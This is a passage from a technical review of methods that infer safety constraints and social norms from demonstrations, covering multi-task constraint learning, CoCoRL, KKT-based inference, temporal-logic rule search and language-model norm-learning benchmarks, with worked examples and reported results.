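The SafeQIL paper does not compare its method with the one by Hugessen and colleagues, so it is unclear which way of avoiding an explicit constraint works better. Hugessen's method produces a separate cost function that a user can reweight when a new task changes the reward. SafeQIL's Q-values combine safety with one task's reward, and the part that can be separated, φ, measures only how familiar a state is.

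## Fourth view: conclude only what the demonstrations prove

SafeQIL discourages whatever the demonstrators did not do. Taken to its limit, this approach forbids everything untried, and that rule fits any set of demonstrations perfectly. But if all the recorded walkers went from the gate to the door, the rule is useless to someone who wants to reach the greenhouse, because it forbids ground that nobody had a reason to avoid.

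*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, by Kim, Swamy and colleagues, explains why training tends to produce such rules. Learners' policies usually keep some randomness, so they have some chance of entering any state they can reach. Training raises the penalty for states that the learner enters and the expert does not, whether or not those states are dangerous. Penalizing needless prohibitions helps, but most constraints inferred in the 2022 benchmark were still too large.

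Researchers who hold the fourth view want a learner to conclude only what the data support, but they differ over how to treat places that no demonstrator visited. Kim and colleagues collect demonstrations of more tasks, which leaves fewer such places. Lindner and colleagues restrict the agent to behaviour they can prove safe. Chou and colleagues call a place forbidden only if the demonstrator would have gained by going there.

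### Many tasks, one constraint

A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Kim and colleagues use this kind of overlap. They assume that each task k has its own known reward r_k, while all tasks share one unknown cost function c. The three nested searches from the previous section become

score = Σ [ J(expert_k, r_k − λ_k c) − J(π_k, r_k − λ_k c) ], summed over tasks

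where π_k is the learner's policy for task k, λ_k is that task's multiplier, and J is again an average total. They treat the search as a game. One player per task looks for a policy that earns a high reward within the constraint, and an opponent looks for a constraint that these policies break and the experts keep. It works as follows:

1. Discard every candidate constraint that an expert on any task would break.
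2. For each task, train the policy that earns the most reward while its average cost is at most zero.
3. Choose the candidate that makes all the policies trained so far as costly as possible compared with the experts.
4. Repeat, then keep the constraint that does best on held-out data.

Costs can be negative in this setup, so a budget of zero limits the average and is not a hard constraint.

Pooling the tasks makes it harder to forbid too much. A ban on the greenhouse path fits the walkers who go to the door but conflicts with demonstrations by walkers who go to the greenhouse. The separate multipliers also avoid the problem Lindner and colleagues found with shared penalties. A single cost of 1 per lawn crossing fits both the calm and the hurried walkers if their multipliers are 2 and 6, respectively.

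For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that at least one constraint found during training leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero with more training. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates and that the expert is safe, but not that the expert is optimal. The reward result holds because the budget equals the expert's cost, so the expert's policy is always permitted and the best permitted policy must earn at least as much.

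A second theorem covers new tasks drawn at random from the same source as the training tasks. With enough training tasks, the learner nearly matches the experts in reward and safety, on average over tasks. The theorem is very loose, and its proof requires more than two million tasks for 100-step episodes and a generous error tolerance of 0.1. Recovering the constraint exactly takes as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs (400 on a 10 by 10 grid with four moves). Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery unnecessary if the learner will visit only some of the states.

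The first experiments were on single tasks with a simulated ant and used 20 demonstrations for each constraint. When constraints had to be linear in speed or position, the learner found a speed limit of 0.75 to within 0.006 and recovered a position limit almost exactly. Adding noise to the expert's actions made the learned constraint less accurate, but the policy still got more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

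The multi-task test used a maze of 10 by 10 cells with walls that the ant could pass through for a penalty. Each of the ten tasks had its goal in a different cell of the right-hand column. A network trained on one task found all the real walls but also marked 15 of the 64 open cells as walls, including seven of the ten goals. Averaging the outputs of ten networks, each trained on a different task, was no better, with 16 false walls, probably because, for any given goal, nine of the ten networks had no training demonstrations of an expert going there. A single network trained on all ten tasks labelled every cell correctly.

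This clearly shows that one task can be too few. It does not test transfer to an eleventh task, because the learner had expert data for every goal in the column. The data covered so much of the maze that even a rule forbidding everything the expert had not tried might have come close to matching the real walls.

### Mixtures of safe behaviour

Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), relies on the fact that if several behaviours each stay within a limit on average cost, any mixture of them does too. It does not need the rewards or try to identify the constraint.

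Suppose two features of a walk matter: steps on the grass and steps past a window where a baby is asleep. Ann averages 4 steps on the grass per trip and none past the window. Ben averages none on the grass and 6 past the window. An unknown rule charges w₁ for each step on the grass and w₂ for each step past the window, and caps the average total at d. Since both walkers comply, 4w₁ ≤ d and 6w₂ ≤ d. A newcomer who tosses a coin before each trip, and walks like Ann on heads and like Ben on tails, averages 2 steps on the grass and 3 past the window. The newcomer's average cost is

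2w₁ + 3w₂ = ½(4w₁) + ½(6w₂) ≤ ½d + ½d = d

The newcomer therefore complies without knowing w₁, w₂ or d. The proof also works for other proportions, more walkers, and several rules at once.

If a third walker, Cy, avoids both the grass and the window, the three sets of averages form the corners of a triangle. Any behaviour whose averages fall inside it is safe, even if it is not literally a mixture of the three walks. The sloping edge of the triangle is

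(steps on grass)/4 + (steps past window)/6 ≤ 1

One step on the grass and three past the window give 0.75, which is allowed, while three of each give 1.25, which is not. Three of each might be harmless, but the demonstrations cannot prove it, because the real rule could be exactly this edge. Lindner and colleagues show that, in general, no set of behaviours larger than the one within these edges is guaranteed to be safe. CoCoRL turns each edge into a cost function with a budget, and an ordinary constrained planner then finds the best policy for a new reward.

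The guarantee has three conditions. The rules must be weighted sums of features that the learner can measure. Every demonstrator must comply, because a walker who broke the rule with 8 steps on the grass would stretch the triangle to include that behaviour. The limit must apply to the average over trips, not to each trip. The learner also has to estimate each demonstrator's averages from recordings, so it may allow small violations if it has few recordings.

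Performance depends on how good the demonstrators are at their tasks, but safety does not. If rewards are also weighted sums of the features, each reward has an optimal behaviour at a corner of the true safe set. Varied, optimal demonstrators will eventually reveal every corner that matters. For a set with 20 corners, the proof requires about 2,400 demonstrators to give a 95% chance that no reward is lost on a new task. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features.

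Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only replay what the experts did, so it may do very badly on a new task. This is true if the features record every state and action separately, but less true if there are only a few broad features, such as speed and distance, because new behaviour can have the same averages as the experts' behaviour.

The first tests used 100 random seeds and 10 by 10 grids, each with 20 goals and ten cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. CoCoRL was consistently safe and approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards, produced unsafe policies. A simple alternative, which picked the best demonstrated policy for each new reward, did exactly as well as CoCoRL in the original grids and with new goals, as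 expected from Kim's objection. But its policies became unsafe when Lindner and colleagues trained it in a grid with random moves and tested it in one without them. CoCoRL stayed safe because it checks the averages that a policy produces in the new grid.

Another experiment simulated a car at a four-way junction, with five seeds and computer-generated demonstrations. In one test, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In another, it learned among cautious drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed safe throughout and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

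Part of CoCoRL's safety in these tests came from a fallback. When the planner found no policy inside the safe set, the car stopped before the junction and received no reward. Every policy the planner did find was safe.

### Cheaper paths not taken

CoCoRL proves that some behaviour is safe, while Chou and colleagues try to prove that some places are forbidden. If the demonstrator is optimal, any path with a lower cost than the demonstrated one must break a rule, or the demonstrator would have taken it. To use this argument, the learner must know the task's cost function and the dynamics.

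A path that scores better than the demonstration proves only that at least one place on it is forbidden. If the path crosses five cells of unknown status, it rules out just one of the 32 possible combinations, the one in which all five are permitted. If it crosses only one unknown cell, that cell must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of a demonstration fixed and look for better-scoring versions of short stretches. They generate these by hit-and-run sampling, which starts from one path and repeatedly changes it by a random amount in a random direction, always staying among the better-scoring paths that the dynamics allow.

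The learner then gives each cell a value of 0 for permitted or 1 for forbidden. The values along every demonstration must add up to 0, and those along every lower-cost path must add up to at least 1. To test a cell, the learner sets it to 0 and looks for values for the other cells that meet all these conditions. If no such values exist, the cell is certainly forbidden.

On a 5 by 5 grid, there are about 34 million possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations visited all but eight cells, which left 256 possible sets. Ruling out the sets that would have allowed a better path than the one demonstrated left 3. Six of the eight cells were certainly forbidden, and so was at least one of the other two. The data couldn't show which, because no better path passed through only one of those two cells.

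The method can identify with certainty only the outer layer of a forbidden area, one step deep. To prove that a point is forbidden, the learner needs a path on which every other point is known to be safe, so the point must be one step from safe ground. A complete layer would still keep out an agent whose steps are no longer than the layer's depth. However, the learner often finds only part of the layer. For example, it learns little about long, straight edges if the demonstrations only minimize path length.

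Some constraints are much easier to find. In one simulation, a robot had to avoid slopes steeper than 0.05. The learner divided slopes into bands 0.005 wide and recovered the limit exactly from a single demonstration.

Chou and colleagues also recorded people steering a simulated car round a box and between trees. Since people don't steer perfectly, the researchers treated a path as certainly forbidden only if its cost was less than 90% of the recorded path's cost. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that the path was forbidden fell steadily from 1 to 0. The errors were the largest in any of their experiments. The 90% threshold was also an assumption, and a clumsier driver would need a lower one.

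The grid of cells becomes unmanageable when a constraint depends on many quantities. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou and colleagues, 2019) instead describes the safe area by a formula with unknown parameters. Sampling is also impractical for episodes of over 1,000 steps, so Kim and colleagues replaced it when they adapted the 2018 method to their ant. They also relaxed the cell-by-cell calculation, because they assume only that the expert is safe on average. The adapted method had errors of 0.25 in the speed limit and 0.31 in the position limit, while their own method's errors were close to zero. Because of these changes, the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

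### Conditions for an active limit

Another approach examines the demonstration itself instead of searching for cheaper paths. At a demonstrator's chosen path, any small improvement must be either impossible or forbidden. Mathematicians express this through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a cost f and a limit written as g(x) ≤ 0, the best choice x satisfies

g(x) ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0, λ g(x) = 0 and ∇f(x) + λ∇g(x) = 0

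where ∇ is the gradient, or rate of change, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The third condition says that λ can be positive only if the limit is active, meaning that the demonstrator is right up against it.

Suppose a driver wants to travel at 130 km/h and has a cost of (v − 130)² at speed v. The speed limit L is unknown, and g(v) = v − L. If the driver travels at 100, the gradient of the cost is 2 × (100 − 130) = −60. The last condition then gives −60 + λ = 0, so λ = 60. Because λ is positive, the limit must be active, so L is 100. If the driver travels at 130, the gradient and λ are both 0, and we learn only that L is at least 130.

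For a whole journey, further terms account for the dynamics, such as how quickly a car can slow down. The conditions hold at any local optimum, so the demonstrator's path only has to be better than similar paths, not all possible ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou et al., 2020) uses these conditions, and classes a state as certainly safe or certainly unsafe only if it has the same status under every constraint consistent with them.

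The simplest case is a straight boundary. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, show that a learner can recover such boundaries exactly, given their number and when the demonstrator touched each one. On a flat floor, for example, two points of contact determine the line of a wall. Without that information, their algorithm searches for the boundary and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions, adjusting one while holding the other fixed. It adds boundaries one at a time until another would improve the fit too little. They prove that the search for each boundary converges, but not that it finds the true one. The method also assumes linear dynamics and a known quadratic cost.

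### Choosing which demonstrations to request

Demonstrations in which no limit is active reveal little about where the limits are. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, therefore let the learner choose where each new demonstration should start and end. This is active constraint learning, and the learner works in rounds:

1. Use the KKT conditions to find the points where existing demonstrations touch the boundary, and the direction in which it faces there.
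2. Fit a Gaussian process to these points. This is a statistical model that gives both an estimate of the constraint and a measure of uncertainty at every location.
3. Draw several plausible constraints from the model, and find the most uncertain point on the boundary of each.
4. Ask for demonstrations that start and end on either side of such a point, so that the shortest safe path should press against the boundary there.

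Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing the start and end points at random. They measured the share of test locations that each method correctly classed as safe or unsafe:

| Simulated system | Chosen by the learner | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

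Most locations are easy to classify because they are far from any boundary, so the error rates are more informative. On the third obstacle, the error fell from 5.1% to 0.4%, and with the quadcopter it fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. Qiu and colleagues also report fewer errors with a seven-jointed robot arm, both simulated and real, but give no accuracy figures because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

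The method assumes known dynamics, a known cost function and locally optimal demonstrations. It also assumes that someone can supply a demonstration from any requested starting point. In the experiments, the minimum estimated chance that a requested point was permitted was only 30% for some requests, so a person could be asked to start somewhere forbidden. A robotics laboratory could probably handle such requests, but drivers on a motorway can't start wherever the method requires.

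### Counterfactual KKT

Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement to know the dynamics. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, combines the KKT conditions with the invented higher-reward paths mentioned in the introduction. It works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take a 24-step stretch of a demonstration and add random changes to its actions, producing 64 variants. Use the network to predict where each one leads.
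3. Add up the reward over each variant, plus an estimate of the reward still to come from its final state.
4. Compare this total with the same calculation for the expert's own actions. Label a variant as unsafe if it scores higher.
5. Train a second network, which represents the constraint, to give these variants high values and to satisfy the KKT conditions approximately on the demonstrations.

The reward still to come matters because a robot can gain speed by lunging forward and then fall over.

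Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher-scoring variant must break the constraint at some step if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions and estimates are exact. If the variant never broke the constraint, the expert could have followed it and then continued in the best permitted way. That whole path would be permitted and would score higher than the expert's, which is impossible if the expert is optimal.

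These conditions never hold exactly, so the labels were checked against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the selected variants contained a violation. The length of the variants mattered for the half-cheetah, which has a limit on its position. None of its selected variants broke the limit at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last step.

The main comparison was with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings without exploring. ICSDICE used the same 50,000 expert steps and another 200,000 from policies that might break the constraint. The table shows the number of steps in violation per 1,000-step episode, followed by the reward, averaged over ten seeds:

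| Task | ICSDICE, violations | Counterfactual KKT, violations | Counterfactual KKT, reward | Invented paths alone, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 1,130 | 246 |
| Ant, joint-speed limit | 82.3 | 15.3 | 2,449 | 276 |
| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 110.6 | 17.6 | 454 | 112 |
| Half-cheetah, position limit | 83.0 | 54.3 | 2,338 | −3 |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 410 | −6 |

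Counterfactual KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations, depending on the task. Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint without unsafe data, but they then trained the robots' policies partly on the 200,000 extra steps, after removing those that the learned constraint classified as unsafe. The test therefore shows that a learner can infer a constraint without unsafe recordings, but not that it can train a good policy without them.

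The last column of the table shows why forbidding too much is a worry. With the invented paths alone, the constraint network rejected every step in the extra recordings, although the true constraints permit between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the task. Using the KKT conditions alone permitted too much on four of the five tasks. The combined method came closer to the true percentages but was still too strict on all five tasks. For the hopper, it permitted 24% of the steps, while the true constraints permit 45%.

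In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues marked as forbidden the 15% of locations with the highest scores under each method. They then measured overlap, which is the area that the learned and true constraints both forbid, divided by the area that either forbids. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. Because the 15% was fixed, the test shows whether a method can find where the walls are, but not whether it correctly estimates how much space they take up.

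When the form of the constraint is known, the KKT conditions and a learned model of the dynamics can be enough to estimate it without invented paths. From one demonstration, this simpler version estimated the half-cheetah's position limit as −2.98 (the true value was −3). For an ant with the same limit, it estimated −2.05. Zhang and colleagues link the larger error to demonstrations that fit the KKT conditions less well.

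The known reward is harder to replace. When Zhang and colleagues substituted a network trained to predict its values, the half-cheetah spent 134 steps per episode violating constraints. Also training the network to match the reward's gradients reduced this to 51 steps, but computing those gradients requires the true reward.

The method also depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. The 2018 method partly allowed for imperfect demonstrators, but Counterfactual KKT treats any variant that scores higher than the expert as unsafe. If a driver brakes a little earlier than necessary, a slightly faster variant would score higher without breaking any rule, but the learner would treat it as forbidden.

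## Fifth view: rules should be recovered as statements people can read

The constraint that Counterfactual KKT learns is a neural network. An engineer can test it on particular states but can't tell from its weights why it permits one state and forbids another. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this complaint about learned safety costs in general, and adds that they are often too tied to one task to use in another. People also need to teach their rules to newcomers and argue about them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) argues that this would be hard if norms had no symbolic, language-like structure. On the fifth view, a learner should therefore produce a statement such as "stop before entering the junction".

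### Rules about order and timing

"Stop before entering" is also hard to express as a cost on states and actions. A car that enters a junction at 10 km/h may or may not have stopped a moment earlier, but a cost that depends only on position and speed is the same in both cases. The cost would work if the state also recorded whether the car had stopped, but each yes-or-no fact about the past can double the number of states, and which facts to record depends on the rule, which hasn't been learned yet. Liu and colleagues mention another option in their survey, a neural network that assigns a cost to a whole path, but nobody could read that rule either.

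Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and timing. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use it to describe a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot recharges on yellow tiles and must avoid red ones, which are lava. Blue tiles are water, and a wet robot must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges. They write the last rule as

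H( (yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown) )

H means "at every step so far", P means "at some point in the past", and S means "since". The other symbols stand for "and" (∧), "if … then" (⇒) and "not" (¬). In English, whenever the robot is on a yellow tile and has ever been on a blue one, it must not have touched blue since it was last on brown.

Statements like this are easy to combine. Joining two of them with "and" requires the robot to obey both, whereas adding two rewards requires someone to choose their relative weights. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also show how fragile a learned reward can be. Their robot avoided the lava on the original grid, but when they removed one recharging tile, the robot crossed the lava using the same reward.

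### Scoring candidate statements

To choose between statements, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare how often the demonstrations satisfy each one with how often random actions would:

score = N × [ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

N is the number of demonstrations, p is the share of them that satisfy the statement, and q is the share of random runs that do. The method rejects any statement that the demonstrations satisfy less often than random runs do. Every other statement has a probability proportional to exp(score).

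Suppose all five demonstrations satisfy a statement. If half of random runs also satisfy it, exp(score) is 32. If nine-tenths of them do, exp(score) is only 1.7, because the demonstrator would probably have complied by accident. If one of the five demonstrations violates the statement that half of random runs satisfy, exp(score) falls from 32 to 2.6, so a single violation weakens the evidence for the statement without ruling it out.

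Estimating q is slow, so the algorithm uses the fact that some statements imply others. It starts with the strictest and skips any statement that fits no more demonstrations than a stricter one directly above it. With five demonstrations and 930 candidates, it estimated q only 172 times. It took about 95 seconds and chose exactly the rule about drying off.

This was an easy test, because the five demonstrations were meant to convey the rule and the list of candidates included it. The score is also biased towards strict rules. When two statements fit the same demonstrations and one implies the other, the stricter one never scores lower. Only the limited grammar prevents the learner from forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do. The comparison with random actions is another weakness, because a robot heading for a yellow tile behaves very differently from a random one, so a statement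 that merely describes an efficient route can be mistaken for a rule.

In a follow-up, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) dropped the fixed list of candidates. Their method alternates between guessing which other paths the rule would accept or reject and sampling rules that fit those guesses. They report that it can identify a task from one or two demonstrations.

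### ILCL: a search for formulas

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) compares the demonstrations with the behavior of an agent that pursues the task's reward, which is a better comparison than random actions. The method, inverse logic-constraint learning, adapts the game that Kim and colleagues devised for several tasks, replacing the cost function with a temporal-logic formula.

The formulas consist of comparisons, such as "distance to the red region > 0.2", joined by "and", "or" and five temporal operators: next, always, eventually, until and release. ("A until B" requires A to hold until B happens, and "A release B" requires B to hold until A happens.) There are far too many possible formulas to list, so Cho and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations:

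1. Start with simple formulas that contain one temporal operator, plus some larger random ones.
2. For each formula, find the thresholds that give it the best score. The score is the share of the learner's past paths that break the formula, or zero if any demonstration breaks it.
3. Subtract a penalty for length, and keep the formulas that do best.
4. Create new formulas by swapping parts between two of them, replacing or deleting a part, or inserting an operator. Then return to step 2.

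The search stops when a formula accepts every demonstration and rejects all the learner's paths. The learner then trains a new policy under this formula, adds the policy's paths to the collection, and searches again. After several rounds, it keeps the formula whose policy acts most like the expert.

Training a policy under a formula is difficult because whether an action is allowed can depend on earlier events. Cho and colleagues convert the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that tracks facts such as "the agent has already reached green", and add the automaton's state to the agent's own. The agent then records only the history needed to check the current formula. A path can be judged only once it is complete, so they set the cost of each step to the average verdict on all stored paths that include it. They then train the policy with a Lagrange multiplier, so the constraint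 is soft in training although it is hard in theory, as in the work of Anwar and colleagues.

The experiments used four simulated tasks, with 20 to 100 demonstrations each. In two navigation tasks, an agent had to treat coloured regions in a certain way or visit them in a certain order. In the other two, a roller had to press on a surface only between two points, and a gripper had to keep a peg in contact with a hole while inserting it. The five baselines were three methods that learn a cost for each state and action, including the one by Kim and colleagues, and two imitation methods that divide behaviour into stages.

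ILCL had the lowest violation rate in all four training environments and earned about as much reward as the expert. Its worst violation rate, on the first navigation task, was 32.5%, which Cho and colleagues report as 50.4% below the best baseline. In the roller task, one imitation method broke the rule in only 21% of episodes but earned little reward. Two of the cost-based methods earned high rewards in the roller and peg tasks, but only by breaking the rule.

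The poor results of the cost-based methods are unsurprising, because a cost per state cannot express these rules. None of the baselines used temporal logic, so the tests do not show whether ILCL's search is better than other ways of finding formulas. Cho and colleagues also tried the learned formulas in new environments, including on a real robot arm.

The published examples of learned rules are close to the true rules. In the first navigation task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 from red at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue until within 0.08 of green. The learned thresholds were 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. The learned formula has a slightly different structure, but this matters only if the agent starts at green.

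The second task shows that a formula can be correct, or nearly correct, and still be hard to read. The true rule was to visit red, then green, then blue. ILCL's version was "(eventually blue, until green), until red", which means almost the same thing, but most people would have to work through it step by step to confirm that.

### Rules that a group shares

Norms depend partly on what people expect of each other. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, a newcomer assumes that everyone in a group follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. If several people pass up something they would presumably like, the newcomer concludes that a norm forbids it. The newcomer then complies too, which gives the next newcomer more evidence that the norm exists.

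For each possible norm, the newcomer compares how likely an action would be with and without it. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, as in the maximum-entropy model. Suppose a neighbour's apple is worth 1, leaving it is worth 0, and breaking a norm costs 1. With no norm, the chance that someone leaves the apple is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. With a norm against taking it, the two options are equally good and the chance is 50%. If the newcomer starts with a 5% belief in the norm and sees one person leave an apple, Bayes' rule gives

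(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.27) = 0.09

The belief rises from 5% to 9%. After ten such observations it reaches 96%, just above the 95% at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents start to comply. If the newcomer then sees a theft, the belief drops to just under 95%. Because the newcomer assumes the norm is shared, the ten observations can each come from a different person.

They tested the model in a simulated world where agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a river gets dirtier. A newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, such as an obligation for cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. Out of 68 possible norms, the newcomer learned most of the true ones within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned habits by trial and error needed millions. The exception was an obligation for farmers to pay cleaners. Farmers had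 to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer's average belief in this norm reached only 40%.

The newcomer also learned many norms that did not exist. By the end it had found 83% of the true norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were true, down from 47% a quarter of the way through. For example, it inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. The newcomer updated its belief in each norm separately, so evidence for "clean the river at 30% dirt" also counted towards "clean the river at 40%".

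Another experiment replaced each agent that died with a newcomer that knew none of the norms. A ban on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each applied to only two of the six agents, so there were few examples to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also chose at random which norms to follow, and they often abandoned an obligation halfway through.

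In a third experiment, three agents started with no established norms and came to agree on some. Many were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. This shows that a rule can persist because learners assume that norms are shared, even if nobody benefits from it or punishes violations. It also means that a group of such learners can turn a coincidence into a norm.

### Rules proposed by language models

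Language models can propose rules without a grammar or a list of candidates. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write many short Python programs that might explain an agent's recorded actions, and weight each program by how well it predicts those actions. The action a program predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions split ε equally. With six possible actions and ε set to 0.1, each wrong prediction makes a program 45 times less likely than a correct one would.

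Ten people acted out simple scripts in a grid world, and 25 others tried to predict their next moves. The programs predicted people's actions about as well as the human predictors did, and better than three other methods. The programs were better than people at repetitive patterns but worse at scripts such as patrolling the grid clockwise. However, a program such as "wait for the green light, then go" describes the whole behaviour and does not separate the driver's goal from the rule. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) also recovers readable code from expert behaviour, but the code is a reward function, so any rule in it is a readable penalty.

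In other projects, language models write the constraints. In *LogicGuard* (2025), one model acts, and another reviews its complete runs and writes temporal-logic laws for it. A law can concern only conditions that occurred in a run. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), a robot stores a user's constraint as text, which a language model rewrites as the robot learns more about the user. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes learning constraints from both good and bad demonstrations and tests the idea in a small text-based navigation task.

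The most informative test is *NormGym*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026). A language model joins a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, that follows one of 50 arbitrary norms about where to walk, how to queue or who may sit where. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks the norm. For 200 steps, the model pursues its own task and keeps a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. The model then gets new tasks in which the shortest route always breaks the norm, and it can no longer revise its statement.

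Claude Opus 5 completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. People scored 88%, but this figure uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it overstates how well a typical person would do. Newer models are already in use.

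The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from compliant behaviour. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another group. It saw 173 such moves go unpunished but revised the hypothesis only after it was penalised itself. These results are a bad sign for learning from demonstrations, which usually consist entirely of compliant behaviour. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the models had a permanent record of violations but could see only the last ten steps of everything else. A model with the full recordings might do better.

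Fine-tuning a small model on related norms raised its success rate on new norms from 0% to 13.7% at best, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found that models also confuse norms with personal habits. A model had to answer difficult questions with two other agents, who ignored it unless its messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. The other agents also had habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm required only one symbol, but the model's written rule also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". When Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, most models did worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying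 has a downside.

Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave all the other agents in NormGym a harmless habit. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms. But it had already mastered these norms, and red crosses showed exactly which moves were wrong. The agents in *Reading the Room* answered only "No response", which is closer to how people often react to a breach of manners.

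### Missing words and wrong statements

A learner can find only rules that its vocabulary can express. Cho and colleagues gave ILCL features related to the true rules, including the contact force in the roller task. Without that feature, no formula could have expressed the requirement that the roller press on the surface, and the search would have returned the best-scoring formula built from other features. Language models have a much larger vocabulary, but the recordings still have to contain the relevant facts. If recordings of merging cars do not include the weather, a model can propose "leave more room in the rain", but there is no way to test that rule against the recordings.

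Ye and colleagues instead have experts write the rules, because they think the responsible institution should decide what is required, and train the robot to recognise what the words refer to. For example, a rule might forbid leaving a fragile cup near the edge of a table. From a camera image, a network estimates a 0.9 probability that the cup is fragile and 0.8 that it is near the edge. Multiplying these gives 0.72 for the whole condition. Training needs labels only for whether each scene satisfies the rule, which saves a lot of work. But 0.8 for "fragile" and 0.9 for "near" would give the same product, so what the network learns to classify as "fragile" may not match what the expert means by the word.

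A readable rule can also fit the behaviour and still be wrong. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), a language model wrote programs to reproduce people's wrong answers to visual puzzles, and 8,246 unique programs passed the checks. Each program gives rules a person may have used, but reproducing an answer does not prove the person used those rules.

People can read an inferred rule and reject it if it makes no sense, but this check can fail because many real norms have no obvious purpose. A ban on moving while facing east seems pointless, but so might "take off your hat indoors" to a visitor who had never heard of the custom. This is why Li and colleagues could reasonably test models on arbitrary norms.

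Errors in technical rules can be even harder to spot. The true rule in the peg task required the peg to tilt by more than 34.88° at some point. ILCL's formula required a tilt between 34.68° and 39.44°. The upper limit was not part of the true rule, but it looks just as plausible as the lower one.

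## What demonstrations leave undetermined

The false upper limit on the peg's tilt fitted every demonstration, so no one could have detected the error from those recordings alone. Other methods have the same problem, whether they represent rules as forbidden cells, costs or formulas. More demonstrations remove some of the ambiguity, but some remains no matter how many people we record.

### Places nobody needed to visit

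Suppose there is a pond behind the house, far from both routes to the door. The walkers would stay away from it whether or not it was forbidden, so their routes can't show whether it is. Yue, Li and Liu found the same problem in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In two of their four small test grids, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route.

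More demonstrations help determine whether a place is off limits only if they include tasks that would make it worth visiting, and sometimes no such task exists. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, two cells on a 5 by 5 grid stayed undecided. Chou and colleagues point out that when the goal is to travel the shortest distance, no choice of start and finish would reveal whether those cells are off limits.

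The inside of a forbidden area is also uncertain, since demonstrations can prove only its outer layer forbidden. Chou and colleagues prove that this layer shrinks to the boundary for an agent that moves continuously. The uncertainty hardly matters if the agent stays outside the area, but if it starts inside, the demonstrations would not establish where it may go.

### Rules that look like preferences

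The walkers may avoid the grass because of a rule or because they like the flower beds along the path. The maximum-entropy model predicts that 5% of walkers will cross if crossing carries a penalty of 5. It makes the same prediction if there is no rule and the flower beds are worth 5.

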